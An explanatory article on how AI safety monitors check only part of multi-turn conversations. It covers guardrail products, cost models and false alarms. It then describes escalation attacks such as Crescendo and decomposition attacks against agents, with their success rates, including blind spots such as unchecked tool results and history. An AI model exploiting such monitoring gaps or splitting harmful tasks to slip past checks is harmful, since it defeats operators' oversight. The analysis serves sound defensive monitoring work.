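# Sparse checking of multi-turn conversations and attacks spread across turns

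## What does it mean to check only part of a conversation, and why do operators do it?

In sparse checking, a safety monitor reads only part of a conversation between a person and an AI system, such as the newest message or the system's final answer. Companies that run chat assistants do this because reading every conversation in full at every step costs money and keeps users waiting. A known weakness is that a user can spread a harmful goal over several requests that each look harmless, and a monitor that reads them one at a time may find nothing to flag.

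Attacks spread across turns take two main forms. In an escalation attack, such as Crescendo, the best-known example, the user starts with harmless requests and moves towards a forbidden one in small steps. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into parts and asks for each part separately. How well a monitor detects either kind depends heavily on how much of the conversation it reads, and when.

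### How a conversation reaches the model and the monitor

A language model keeps no memory of a chat between replies, so the application that runs the chat stores the conversation and sends the model the history along with each new user message. *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a documentation page for Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that rents out access to language models, gives an example. A user asks for two pop songs, the model names two, and the user then asks for two heavy metal songs. The request that goes to the model contains all three messages. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so on the twentieth turn the request contains nineteen finished turns and the new message, unless the application trims old history to save space.

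Agents work the same way, except that more parties add text to the conversation. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a web browser or an email account. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the tool's output joins the conversation for the next step (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). An agent's conversation can therefore contain emails and web pages that the user didn't write.

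So the full history is nearly always available when a monitor runs. If an operator gives the monitor only part of it, the operator either chose to do so or kept a default that someone else chose.

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests as a first layer of defence. Pramod and colleagues call this training brittle, since researchers have found many ways to get harmful content out of trained models. The second layer is a monitor, meaning any system separate from the model's own training that reads a conversation and can flag or block it. A monitor can be as simple as a list of forbidden words, or it can be a language model itself. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 read a written policy along with the conversation and output "safe" or "unsafe".

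A model needs the whole conversation history to answer a request, so it can also use that history when deciding whether to refuse, whereas a monitor receives only what the operator sends it.

### Recall and false positives

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Judging a monitor requires both, since one that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%.

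Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms, because nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations in a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy 999 innocent users, and sending them all to human reviewers would mean paying for 1,089 reviews. Pramod and colleagues therefore fix the largest false-positive rate the operator can tolerate and measure how much recall a monitor achieves within it. Their limit is 10%, which would be very generous for a public chat service, since in this example it would allow 9,990 false alarms a day.

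Operators adjust a threshold to balance how much harmful material a filter catches against how many false alarms it raises. In Bedrock's content filters, this threshold is called "filter strength". At LOW, the filter blocks only material it rates as harmful with high confidence. At HIGH, it also blocks material it rates as harmful with low confidence, so it catches more but raises more false alarms.

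A false-positive rate can also be measured per check, in which case the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a conversation rises with the number of checks. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and checks every turn of a twenty-turn conversation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. In practice they are not quite independent, because a harmless conversation about an odd subject tends to look odd at every turn, so the true figure is usually lower, though still well above 1%. Published results sometimes give the rate per check and sometimes per conversation, and the two are not comparable.

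### View, cadence and scoring rule

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, cadence and scoring rule. The view is the part of the conversation the monitor reads when it makes a judgement. The cadence is when it makes judgements. The scoring rule turns what the monitor has read into a suspicion score.

In symbols, let τ be the transcript of a conversation, a list of messages. The view V(τ) is a subset of those messages, and the cadence C(τ) is a subset of the positions 1, 2, …, |τ|. At each position t in the cadence the scoring rule f produces a suspicion score σₜ. In the Oxford experiments the score runs from 1 to 10, and for most models it is the average of five runs. The operator picks a threshold θ, and the monitor raises its first flag at

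t* = min{ t ∈ C(τ) : σₜ ≥ θ }.

If no score ever reaches θ, there is no flag.

How much of a transcript a monitor reads (its view) and how often it checks (its cadence) are separate choices, and both matter. In one of the benchmark's transcripts, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and to mailing out the stolen data at message 67, and the tool call at message 68 completes the attack. A monitor that read the entire transcript once, after message 71, would see all of this too late to prevent any of it.

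A monitor that sees only part of a conversation has a limit that better scoring can't remove. Suppose each of the five turns in a harmful conversation also appears, word for word, in some harmless conversation. A monitor that reads one turn at a time must give the same score to identical turns, so it can't flag a turn in the harmful conversation without also flagging it in the harmless one. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the evidence of harm is in the combination of turns, which it doesn't see. Real attacks rarely hide their purpose this completely. Individual turns often carry some trace of the goal, and the one-message monitor in the Oxford benchmark caught many decomposition attacks. But as attackers remove those traces, a per-turn check has less evidence to use.

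A monitor's performance also depends on what it is asked to rate, even when it reads the same messages. Two of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested read the full history up to the present message. One rated the intent of the whole conversation, and the other rated only what the agent was doing at that moment. On attacks that arrive through a tool's output, the first scored 0.52, about chance, and the second scored 0.985 on a standard measure of how well a monitor tells harmful from harmless transcripts.

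The common designs differ as follows. The last column takes a conversation that has just finished its tenth turn.

| Design | View | Cadence | What the monitor reads at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn check | The present turn only | Every turn | User message 10 and reply 10 |
| Last-turn-only setting | The newest message or turn, without the history | Every turn | Often user message 10 alone |
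| Output-only check | The model's reply, without the messages that led to it | Every turn, or only the final output | Reply 10 |
| Windowed check | The last few turns, here three | Every turn | Turns 8 to 10 |
| Whole-context check | Everything from the start to the present turn | Every turn, or at chosen points | Turns 1 to 10 |
| Sampled check | Any of the views above | A random or periodic share of turns or conversations | Nothing, unless turn 10 falls in the sample |

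Some monitors do not fit a single row of the table. Several in the Oxford benchmark read all the user messages and tool outputs so far but leave out the agent's replies. Another uses two model calls. The first picks quotations from the history, and the second scores only those quotations. The second call reads a small amount of text that can come from anywhere in the history, so the monitor depends on the first call picking the right passages.

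### How common products narrow the view

Sparse checking is ordinary practice, and Bedrock is a good example because AWS documents the details. Bedrock operators can attach a "guardrail", a set of filters for things like hateful content, topics the operator has forbidden, attempts to subvert the model, and personal data. By default, the guardrail evaluates the text of every message in a request sent through the Converse interface. Since the request contains the conversation history, this is close to a whole-context check.

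An application can limit what the guardrail checks by wrapping text in a field named guardContent. According to AWS's documentation as of November 2026, if any text in the messages is wrapped this way, the guardrail evaluates only the wrapped text and skips the rest. AWS recommends using the field to check only the most recent message. In the song example, the application wraps the request for heavy metal, and the earlier exchange about pop songs goes to the model unchecked.

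There are exceptions, and AWS's wording is not quite consistent about them. According to a warning on the page, unwrapped content is "skipped entirely", but a later passage says that this depends on which filters the guardrail uses. For example, a word filter still detects banned words in unwrapped text. The guardrail checks a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model, only if the application has wrapped it, whatever the messages contain. If only the system prompt is wrapped, the guardrail still checks all the messages.

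An operator can measure how much text goes unchecked. Bedrock can return a trace with each response that includes the number of characters guarded out of the total. In AWS's example, the application wraps a 39-character request for checking but not the 33-character instruction beside it, and the trace shows 39 of 72 characters guarded.

Some content stays outside the view however the application sets the field. When a model uses tools, a guardrail attached through the Converse interface does not evaluate

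- the results that tools return,
- the descriptions and input formats of the tools, or
- the arguments that the model writes when it calls a tool.

This holds for every type of filter. It makes no difference for a plain chatbot, but for an agent it can hide most of the conversation from the filter, including the parts where trouble is most likely. In a prompt injection attack, the malicious instruction is in a tool result, such as an email the agent opens, and the harm usually happens through a tool call.

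AWS offers operators ways to close this gap themselves. One is a separate interface, described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, that lets the application request a check at any point, including before a tool runs and after it returns a result. The check returns a score between 0 and 1 but doesn't block anything, so the application decides what score is too high and what to do about it. According to AWS's *Concepts*, a request can contain one message or a sequence of several. In the terms above, AWS supplies the scoring rule and the operator supplies the view, the cadence and the threshold, even if the operator sets the view and cadence without thinking about them.

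Administrators can also now overrule narrow settings. In April 2026 AWS described two modes for guardrails that an organisation enforces across an account. "Selective" mode respects the wrappers that individual applications set, while "Comprehensive" mode evaluates everything, whether or not it is wrapped. AWS calls the comprehensive mode the safer default for administrators who do not want to rely on each application's developers to mark content correctly.

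The Python version of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has an option, guardrail_latest_message, that sends only the latest user message to the guardrail. According to Strands Agents' *strands.models.bedrock*, the option was off by default as of 3 December 2026. The TypeScript version has the same option under another name, also off by default. According to Strands Agents, it works by putting the guardContent wrapper around the latest user message. The software looks for the last user message that contains text or an image, because during tool use the last item in the list may be a tool result, and checking only that item would miss what the user wrote.

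The Strands Agents user guide says the switch can improve performance and cut costs in conversations "where earlier messages have already been validated". That reasoning holds for some filters, such as one that looks for banned words. A message that contained no banned word at turn 3 still contains none at turn 12, so checking it again is wasted effort. The reasoning does not hold when a user spreads a goal across several turns, because the earlier checks validated each message alone and never examined the messages together.

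LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many different models, has a similar option, labeled experimental, that operators also have to turn on. According to a Chinese translation of its guide, LiteLLM's *Bedrock 防護欄*, the option sends Bedrock only the most recent user message, or only the model's output when the check comes after the reply.

Two guardrail plugins for Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, received the full chat history but always examined only the final message, according to *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a report by the contributor abhisekmazumdar. One plugin searches for text patterns and the other keeps a chatbot to permitted topics. In the report's example, a user first asks for something that a guardrail would normally catch, then sends a follow-up that is harmless by itself. The guardrail passes the conversation because it checks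 only the follow-up.

The example is a little weaker than it looks, because a plugin that runs at every turn would have checked the first message when it was the latest one. The plugin can still miss a violation if the first message was never checked, for instance because the site's owner switched the guardrail on mid-conversation, or if the violation lies in the two messages together. The report's main proposal is a plugin, or an option on the existing ones, that scans each user message in the history individually. This would cover the unchecked message but not a violation that exists only in the combination, and it would leave out the model's replies. In May 2026 the choice between the proposals was still on the list of remaining tasks, so the plugins may have changed since.

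### Why AWS advises starting with the latest input

The vendor, AWS, also recommends checking less of the conversation. In March 2026 four AWS employees published a guide to good practice, *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, which lists "over-applying guardrails to conversation history" among the most common pitfalls in conversational AI. They advise operators to have the guardrail read only the user's newest message, or at most the last few turns. AWS's general documentation, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, similarly tells developers of conversational applications that they might need to evaluate only the user input and discard the history.

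The guide's main argument is that checking the whole conversation can leave users stuck. For example, a shop's guardrail might forbid any discussion of bananas. A customer asks whether the shop sells bananas, and the guardrail blocks the question. The customer then asks to book a flight. If the guardrail evaluates the whole history, it blocks this request too, because the banana question is still there, and it will keep blocking whatever the customer asks next. If it evaluates only the latest message, the customer can carry on.

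Cost and delay are the other reasons. AWS charges for guardrails by the amount of text they process, for each filter the operator has switched on. If a guardrail rereads the history at every turn, the operator of a twenty-turn conversation pays to check the opening message twenty times. Long histories make this worse. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, a follow-up to the guide, covers coding assistants, which produce thousands of characters in a session and send earlier code back with every turn.

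Guardrails add delay because each step normally waits for the one before it. The guardrail checks the user's input, the model writes its answer only if the input passes, and the guardrail then checks the answer before the user gets it. (Streamed replies, which appear word by word, need their own settings.) In AWS's sample response for a blocked request, the guardrail accounts for 240 of 721 milliseconds, with 39 characters of guarded text. An application can save time by running the input check and the model at the same time, but then the operator pays for the model's answer even when the guardrail blocks the question.

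AWS cautions in the guide that the best number of turns to evaluate varies with the application and its safety needs, because "some attacks can span across several conversation turns". It suggests that operators consider starting with a single turn and adjusting from there.

Saving money and time is a sound, if limited, reason to check only part of a conversation. The lockout argument is weaker, because reading the full history traps the customer in the banana example only when combined with the scoring rule. The guardrail flags any text that contains the forbidden topic, so once the topic has appeared, it flags every later turn. A monitor that read the same history but scored whether the current request is acceptable, given what came before, would let the customer book the flight. The Oxford benchmark's two full-history monitors differ in much this way.

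Operators can also remove the lockout without checking less of the conversation. When a guardrail blocks a user's message, Strands Agents by default overwrites that message in the stored history so that follow-up questions aren't blocked for the same reason. This can make attacks that span turns harder to detect, because a later check of the whole conversation would have only a placeholder in place of the message already flagged as suspicious. An operator who wants blocked attempts to count against a user later needs to record them elsewhere.

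The advice to start narrow and adjust also doesn't explain how an operator would know when to adjust. A monitor that reads one message at a time doesn't record the attacks it misses, so its logs look the same whether it missed none or many. AWS gives no figures for how often single-turn evaluation misses an attack, or for how often users get locked out. The same guide describes a detect mode that could help, in which the guardrail evaluates live traffic and reports what it finds without blocking anything. An operator could block based on the latest message and have a second guardrail read the full history in detect mode, at least for a trial period or on a share of the traffic. This would cost some of the money that the narrow setting saves, but it would give an estimate of what that setting misses.

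AWS has since begun to offer a check that uses more than the latest message but less than the whole log. On 29 November 2026 it announced "stateful" guardrails, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a news summary. The application supplies its system prompt and the earlier turns, and the service selects the parts relevant to the current turn. One of the two new checks is meant to find attacks that are spread over several turns or hidden in tool results, and to reduce false alarms. For example, a developer may tell a coding agent to ignore generated files. Read alone, this resembles an attempt to override the agent's instructions, but it is clearly ordinary in context. The history prevents a false alarm here, whereas it causes one in the banana example. The second check covers the agent's tool calls, which a guardrail attached through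 the Converse interface does not check. For now the feature is available only to customers on an approved list, in two American regions, and AWS has published no detection or false-positive rates for it.

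## What does each way of checking cost?

When a language model acts as the monitor, the operator pays for the text it reads and the text it writes. Providers charge for both by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. Pramod and colleagues give the cost of monitoring one conversation as

Cost(M, τ) = κ_in × Σ ℓ(V(τₜ)) + κ_out × N_s × Σ ℓ(oₜ),

where both sums run over the points t in the cadence C(τ) of the monitor M, and τₜ is the transcript up to message t. The function ℓ gives a length in tokens, so ℓ(V(τₜ)) is the size of the monitor's view at point t. What it writes there, usually a short explanation and a score, is oₜ. The prices of one token read and one token written are κ_in and κ_out. N_s is the number of runs averaged into each score. It multiplies only the writing, because a server can read a conversation once and generate several answers from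 it.

### Reading costs in a twenty-turn conversation

Suppose a conversation has n turns of L tokens each. A per-turn check reads every turn once, which makes nL tokens. A whole-context check at every turn reads L tokens at the first turn, 2L at the second and so on, which makes

L(1 + 2 + … + n) = L × n(n + 1)/2.

The total number of tokens read by the per-turn check grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. The whole-context check rereads the conversation so far at every turn, so its total grows roughly with the square of the length. With 20 turns of 600 tokens, the per-turn check reads 12,000 tokens and the whole-context check reads 126,000. At 40 turns, the totals are 24,000 and 492,000.

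| Design | Turns read, counting repeats | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Per-turn check | 20 | 12,000 |
| One whole-context check at the end | 20 | 12,000 |
| Whole-context check on a random 10% of turns | 21 on average | 12,600 on average |
| Whole-context check every fifth turn | 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50 | 30,000 |
| Four-turn window at every turn | 1 + 2 + 3 + (17 × 4) = 74 | 44,400 |
| Whole-context check at every turn | 210 | 126,000 |

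The first three designs use almost the same number of tokens. The per-turn check can intervene at any point in the conversation, but it never examines two turns together. The check at the end examines all the turns together, but only after the model has given its last answer. The random check covers the history as it stood at about two points, and in some conversations it never runs. An operator with a budget of about 12,000 tokens per conversation therefore has to choose among them by what they cover and when they run, rather than by token use.

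They are this close only at around 20 turns. Random checks and checks at every fifth turn reread the history, so the number of tokens they read also grows with the square of the conversation's length, though with a smaller constant factor. At 40 turns, checking a random 10% of turns reads 49,200 tokens on average, about twice as many as the per-turn check.

Real turns also vary in length, and the cost of whole-context checks depends on when the long turns arrive. *TurnCost* (2026), a paper on the running costs of coding agents, points out that each token added to an agent's context is billed again on every later turn. A whole-context monitor also rereads earlier tokens at each check. If the user pastes in a 10,000-token document at turn 1, checks at all twenty turns read 200,000 extra tokens. If the user pastes it in at turn 20, they read 10,000 extra. Pramod and colleagues say that the length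 profile of real transcripts and limits on cadence matter more in practice than the growth rates.

The formula leaves out the instructions that the monitor has to read at every check. With a safety policy of 1,000 tokens, twenty per-turn checks read 20,000 tokens of policy and 12,000 tokens of conversation, for a total of 32,000. One check at the end reads the policy once, for a total of 13,000. A long policy can therefore make per-turn checking use more than twice as many tokens as a single check at the end, even when each check views very little of the conversation and the two designs tie in the table.

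### Reusing computation for text already read

A model must process every token of its input before it can answer. With prefix caching, a server stores the results of that processing, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the server loads them and processes only what is new. This suits conversations well because each request repeats the previous one and adds to the end. According to *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), prefix caching does not change the model's outputs.

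To put this into the cost formula, split the tokens read at each check into reused ones and new ones, each with its own price, as *TurnCost* does for agents. In the example, 12,000 of the 126,000 tokens are new at some point and the other 114,000 are repeats. If a reused token costs a tenth of the normal price, the total is equivalent to

12,000 + (114,000 × 0.1) = 23,400

tokens at full price. That is about twice the cost of the per-turn check, where it was more than ten times the cost before.

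If a reused token costs a fraction r of the normal price, checking the whole context at every turn of an n-turn conversation costs 1 + r(n − 1)/2 times as much as checking each turn once. The total cost still grows quadratically with n, but much more slowly than it would without the discount. At r = 0.1, whole-context checks of a 200-turn conversation cost about eleven times as much as per-turn checks.

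A tenth of the base price is now the high end of what the large providers charge for reused input. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed a tenth for most models, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra and a tenth for the older GPT-6 Astra. The example comes to 17,700 tokens at a twentieth and 14,850 at a fortieth.

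The discount applies only to stored text, and both companies charge 25% extra to store text for the shortest period they offer, which raises the 23,400 figure to 26,400. Anthropic's shortest period is five minutes, and each use renews it at no charge. If a user takes longer than that between messages, Anthropic charges full price for the entire history at the next check, plus the storage charge. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the base price for newly stored text.

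These conditions can reverse the order in the table. If a monitor checks every fifth turn, its stored computation may well expire between checks, and the operator then pays for all 30,000 tokens. Checking every turn keeps the store fresh and costs the equivalent of 26,400. Trimming the history to a four-turn window can cost more still, even though the monitor reads less than it would with the full history at every turn. Once the window starts to slide, its text begins at a different turn each time, so the server can't match it to anything stored, and the total only falls from 44,400 to about 41,000.

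Many small text classifiers can't reuse their work from earlier turns, because their processing of early words depends on later ones, so each new turn changes the earlier results. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) compared its monitors with two such classifiers, which had to process the full transcript again at every check. The paper's own monitors could reuse earlier processing, which made checking every action in 96 agent transcripts 3.7 times faster for a model with 27 billion parameters and 1.9 times faster for one with 4 billion. The smaller model gained less because each request has a fixed overhead, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the model is fast. The saving also grew with the length of the transcript.

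A monitor also needs its own store, because one model can't use another's results. So in a cascade, the more expensive second monitor has to read a suspicious conversation from the beginning.

### The example in money

Anthropic's cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million tokens of input for prompts up to 100,000 tokens. At that price, per-turn checks on a million conversations like the one in the example cost $1,200 in reading. Whole-context checks at every turn cost $12,600 without reuse and $2,640 with it, including the storage charge. All three come to a cent or two per conversation at most. (For prompts over 100,000 tokens, the input price is five times higher, so whole-context checks on very long agent sessions cost more than these figures imply.)

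*Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list, lists the content filters in Bedrock's guardrails at $0.15 per 1,000 text units as of August 2026, where a text unit is up to 1,000 characters. A turn of 600 tokens has about 2,400 characters, which rounds up to three units. At that rate, per-turn checks on a million conversations cost $9,000, and whole-context checks at every turn cost $94,500. Adding a filter for forbidden topics doubles both figures.

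AWS lists no lower rate for text that a guardrail has already checked, so its customers pay the full factor of 10.5 for rereading, while an operator running Haiku with caching pays a factor of about 2.2. AWS's advice to check only the latest turn therefore makes more sense at its guardrail prices than at Haiku's prices with caching. The advice also depends on the choice of product, because the same price list includes GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, an open guard model from OpenAI, at $0.07 per million input tokens. Having this model reread a million conversations in full at every turn would cost $8,820 before output, slightly less than the content filters cost for reading each turn once. The two may not detect equally well, but an operator has reason to compare monitor prices before deciding that full history is unaffordable.

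Prices also change fast enough to make old decisions outdated. In December 2024, AWS cut the price of its content filters by 80% to the present rate, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). At the old price, whole-context checks in the example would have cost almost half a dollar per conversation.

Blocking also affects what the operator pays. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that when a guardrail blocks a user's message, the operator pays for the check but not for a reply. When the guardrail blocks the reply, the operator pays for the reply and for checking both it and the user's message.

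### Delay

A check that must finish before the user sees an answer adds to the waiting time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail in commercial use, sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for at least 90% of calls. The guardrail met this target at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, with a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% of calls finishing within about 60 milliseconds. It is fast partly because it writes only a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all of its time reading. It also reuses the stored computation for its instructions, which are the same in every call.

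Since reading takes up most of a check's time, a whole-context check without reuse gets slower as the conversation goes on. At turn 20 it processes 12,000 tokens, compared with 600 for a per-turn check. With reuse, both process about 600 new tokens, and the difference in delay mostly disappears. Extra filters need not add much delay either, because Bedrock runs a guardrail's filters in parallel.

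Checking a conversation after it ends can be cheaper because nobody is waiting for the result. OpenAI takes 30% off its standard rates for eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off for those that can wait up to eight. AWS charges half price for batches on selected models. Operators can use these discounts if they only want to find and ban abusive accounts, but not if they want to stop a harmful answer from reaching the user.

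### False alarms and reviewers

Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. Twenty independent checks with a 1% false-positive rate flag about 18% of harmless conversations, and at a 0.1% rate they flag about 2%. To flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per check.

Treating false alarms as independent is only an approximation, especially for a whole-context monitor, which rereads nearly the same text at each check and is likely to repeat its mistakes. At a 1% rate per check, the share of harmless conversations flagged could be as low as 1%, if the same conversations trigger every false alarm, or as high as 20%, if no conversation triggers more than one. The 18% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the worst case. An operator can avoid the assumption by measuring the false-alarm rate over whole conversations. In one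 of their procedures, Pramod and colleagues set the threshold from the highest score each harmless transcript reaches.

Human review can easily cost more than the monitor. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and takes two minutes per flag, each review costs $1. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, reviewing those flags costs about $10,000 per million conversations, compared with $1,200 for reading every turn once with Haiku. If it wrongly flags 18%, the reviews cost about $180,000. Whole-context checks with caching cost $1,440 more per million conversations than per-turn checks, so on these assumptions they would pay for themselves if they spared reviewers about 0.15% of conversations.

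The Oxford monitors would often raise too many false alarms for a realistic review budget. Pramod and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who let reviewers see only 2% of transcripts. With the Gemma 4 26B model, across the three main monitors and two kinds of attack, no threshold kept false alarms within 2% in five of the six cases. This is because the scores stop at 10. If 5% of harmless transcripts score 10, any threshold that flags anything flags at least those 5%.

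Repeated sampling gives the operator more thresholds to choose from, because an average of five scores can fall between whole numbers. In the experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole-number score per check. With the full history and a threshold of 9, it flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, over the limit of 10%. The only stricter threshold, 10, flagged no harmless transcripts but caught just 55% of the decomposition attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single scores and still caught over 96% within the limit, so an operator should look at how a model's scores are spread before paying for five per check.

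### Where extra spending improves detection

In the Oxford benchmark, reading more of the conversation improves detection of decomposition attacks at a lower cost than using a bigger model. Pramod and colleagues ran the same monitors on several sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family. The table shows recall with at most 10% false positives, and the AUC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing).

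| Model size | What the monitor reads | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | The agent's current message | 0.863 | 69% |
| 2 billion parameters | The full history so far | 0.941 | 88% |
| 27 billion parameters | The agent's current message | 0.930 | 84% |
| 27 billion parameters | The full history so far | 0.963 | 97% |

The small model with the full history beats the large model with one message. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so in the twenty-turn example the small model would need about a fifth less computation than the large one, even if it reused no earlier computation. The comparison is imperfect because the full-history monitor also makes judgements more often and rates the intent of the tasks together, while the single-message monitor rates one action.

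The result doesn't hold for prompt injection, where the better of the small model's two full-history monitors reached an AUC of 0.814 and the large model reading one message reached 0.918. An operator who worries about both kinds of attack therefore has less scope to use a smaller model than a reader might infer from the table.

Spending money on written reasoning helped much less. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, five times as much for Haiku 5.5. At that price, if a monitor writes 60 tokens at each of twenty checks and repeats each judgement five times, the 6,000 tokens it writes per conversation cost as much as reading 30,000. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts that asked only for a probability with versions that asked the monitor to reason step by step first. On Gemma 4, reasoning multiplied the output by 49 to 80 and raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6 27B,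 it multiplied the output by 38 to 113 and lowered the AUC for all four prompts. For one of these prompts, output rose from 235 to 23,573 tokens per transcript and the AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.962.

A fifth prompt had the monitor list up to five guesses about the user's goal and rate each one. On Qwen3.6, it used about 52,600 output tokens per transcript and reached an AUC of 0.965. These results come from two mid-sized models on synthetic transcripts, and a stronger model might make better use of the longer output. Still, they give an operator little reason to have the monitor write long explanations before showing it more of the conversation.

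Reasoning can also break a monitor without anyone noticing. When Pramod and colleagues left Qwen3.6's built-in thinking mode on, the model ran out of output allowance before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest score by default. The AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. An operator can spot this without labelled attacks by counting the monitor's distinct scores, which dropped here from 303 to 10.

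## How do attacks spread across turns work, and how often do they succeed?

In an escalation attack, each request builds on something the model has already said, and the last reply contains the forbidden material. A decomposition attack may never produce such a reply, because the attacker achieves the goal only by combining several answers.

Suppose an operator forbids its assistant to help with surprise parties. In an escalation attack, the user asks about birthday customs, then about a custom the model mentioned, then about how it might work in an office, and ends up with a plan for a surprise party. In a decomposition attack, the user asks for a cake recipe for thirty people, a list of rooms free on Friday, and an email to everyone on the team except Dana. No request or reply mentions a party, and the user puts the answers together to plan one.

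Attackers can combine escalation with splitting a task into parts, and researchers don't all distinguish the two in the same way. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 attack methods, classifies splitting a task within one conversation as a form of escalation. It gives splitting its own category only when the attacker spreads the parts over several conversations.

### The decomposition attack in symbols

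Let H be the event that the user is pursuing a harmful goal, and let m₁, …, mₙ be the messages in the conversation. In a pure decomposition attack,

P(H | mᵢ) ≈ 0 for every i, but P(H | m₁, …, mₙ) ≈ 1.

Both can be true even if every message slightly hints at the goal. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and each of seven messages is five times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. Reading one of them raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 0.5%, which is far too low to act on. If the messages are independent evidence, reading all seven multiplies the odds by 5⁷, or 78,125, and raises the probability to about 99%.

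Pramod and colleagues define the attack as splitting a harmful goal h into requests q₁, …, qₖ that together are enough to accomplish h, though no single one is. An attack can meet this definition and still leave a reader of the full history unsure whether the goal is harmful, because an honest project may need the same parts. For example, the cake, the room and the email could also be for someone else's farewell lunch, which Dana can't attend.

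### Escalation against a hardened model

Crescendo is a jailbreak, a way to get a model to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described it in 2024, and researchers still use it as a standard test.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested Crescendo on a small Llama 3 model and on a version hardened with "circuit breakers". This defence retrains a model so that harmful content produces very different internal activity from before, which disrupts the reply. They ran 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful objectives. Each attempt could last up to ten turns and include up to ten backtracks, in which the attacker withdraws a message that the model refused and tries another. A separate language model scored the results.

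The scorer counted 54.2% of attempts against the hardened model as successful, compared with 64.2% against the original. In the developers' own tests of circuit breakers, only 3.8% of previously unseen single-turn attacks succeeded on average.

The 54.2% is an average of success rates that range from 7% for one objective to 94% for another. It is also approximate, because some attempts apparently weren't counted. If all 20 attempts at each objective had counted, every objective's rate would be a multiple of 5%, but most aren't. The researchers also found that automated scoring didn't always match their definition of success.

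For that reason, they carried out five attacks by hand to study why the attack works. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether a piece of text was harmful. The probe was more than 99% accurate on ordinary single-turn exchanges. The researchers then ran the final harmful reply from each attack through the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The reply's words stayed the same, but the probe tended to classify fewer of them as harmful as the researchers added more of the conversation. The sharpest drop usually came from adding a single earlier turn. When a direct request for the same material replaced the conversation, the share of words classified as harmful rose again.

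Bullwinkel and colleagues think this happens because no message in the conversation supplies an openly harmful context, so the model's internal state stays in a region it normally occupies during harmless exchanges and nothing triggers a refusal or the circuit breakers. This is plausible, but the evidence is five conversations with two versions of one small model. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe may have picked up some other difference between these conversations and its training examples.

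### Decomposition against agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. A language model split each task into an average of six subtasks. The researchers gave seven agents each task whole and then as subtasks. They cleared the conversation after each subtask, as if the next one came from a new account, but kept any changes the agent had made to files and databases.

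Six of the agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the same tasks came in parts, they refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only about a quarter of the whole tasks, and its completion rate roughly doubled, from 15.7% to 32.0%.

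These figures depend less on a judge's opinion than most jailbreak results do. A task counts as complete only if it passes every checkpoint, and about three-quarters of the checkpoints test fixed rules, such as whether a database contains a certain row. But the larger agents attempted each task only once, so their exact rates are less certain.

Refusals explained at most a third of the failures on decomposed tasks. In the rest, the agent tried to do the work and made mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer decomposed tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attributed this to overthinking. The number of subtasks made no consistent difference.

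An attacker could avoid refusals by using a model without safety training. But when Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, it refused none of them and completed none. An attacker therefore has a reason to split a hard task into pieces and give them to a strong, guarded model. The researchers cite a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers divided an espionage campaign into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

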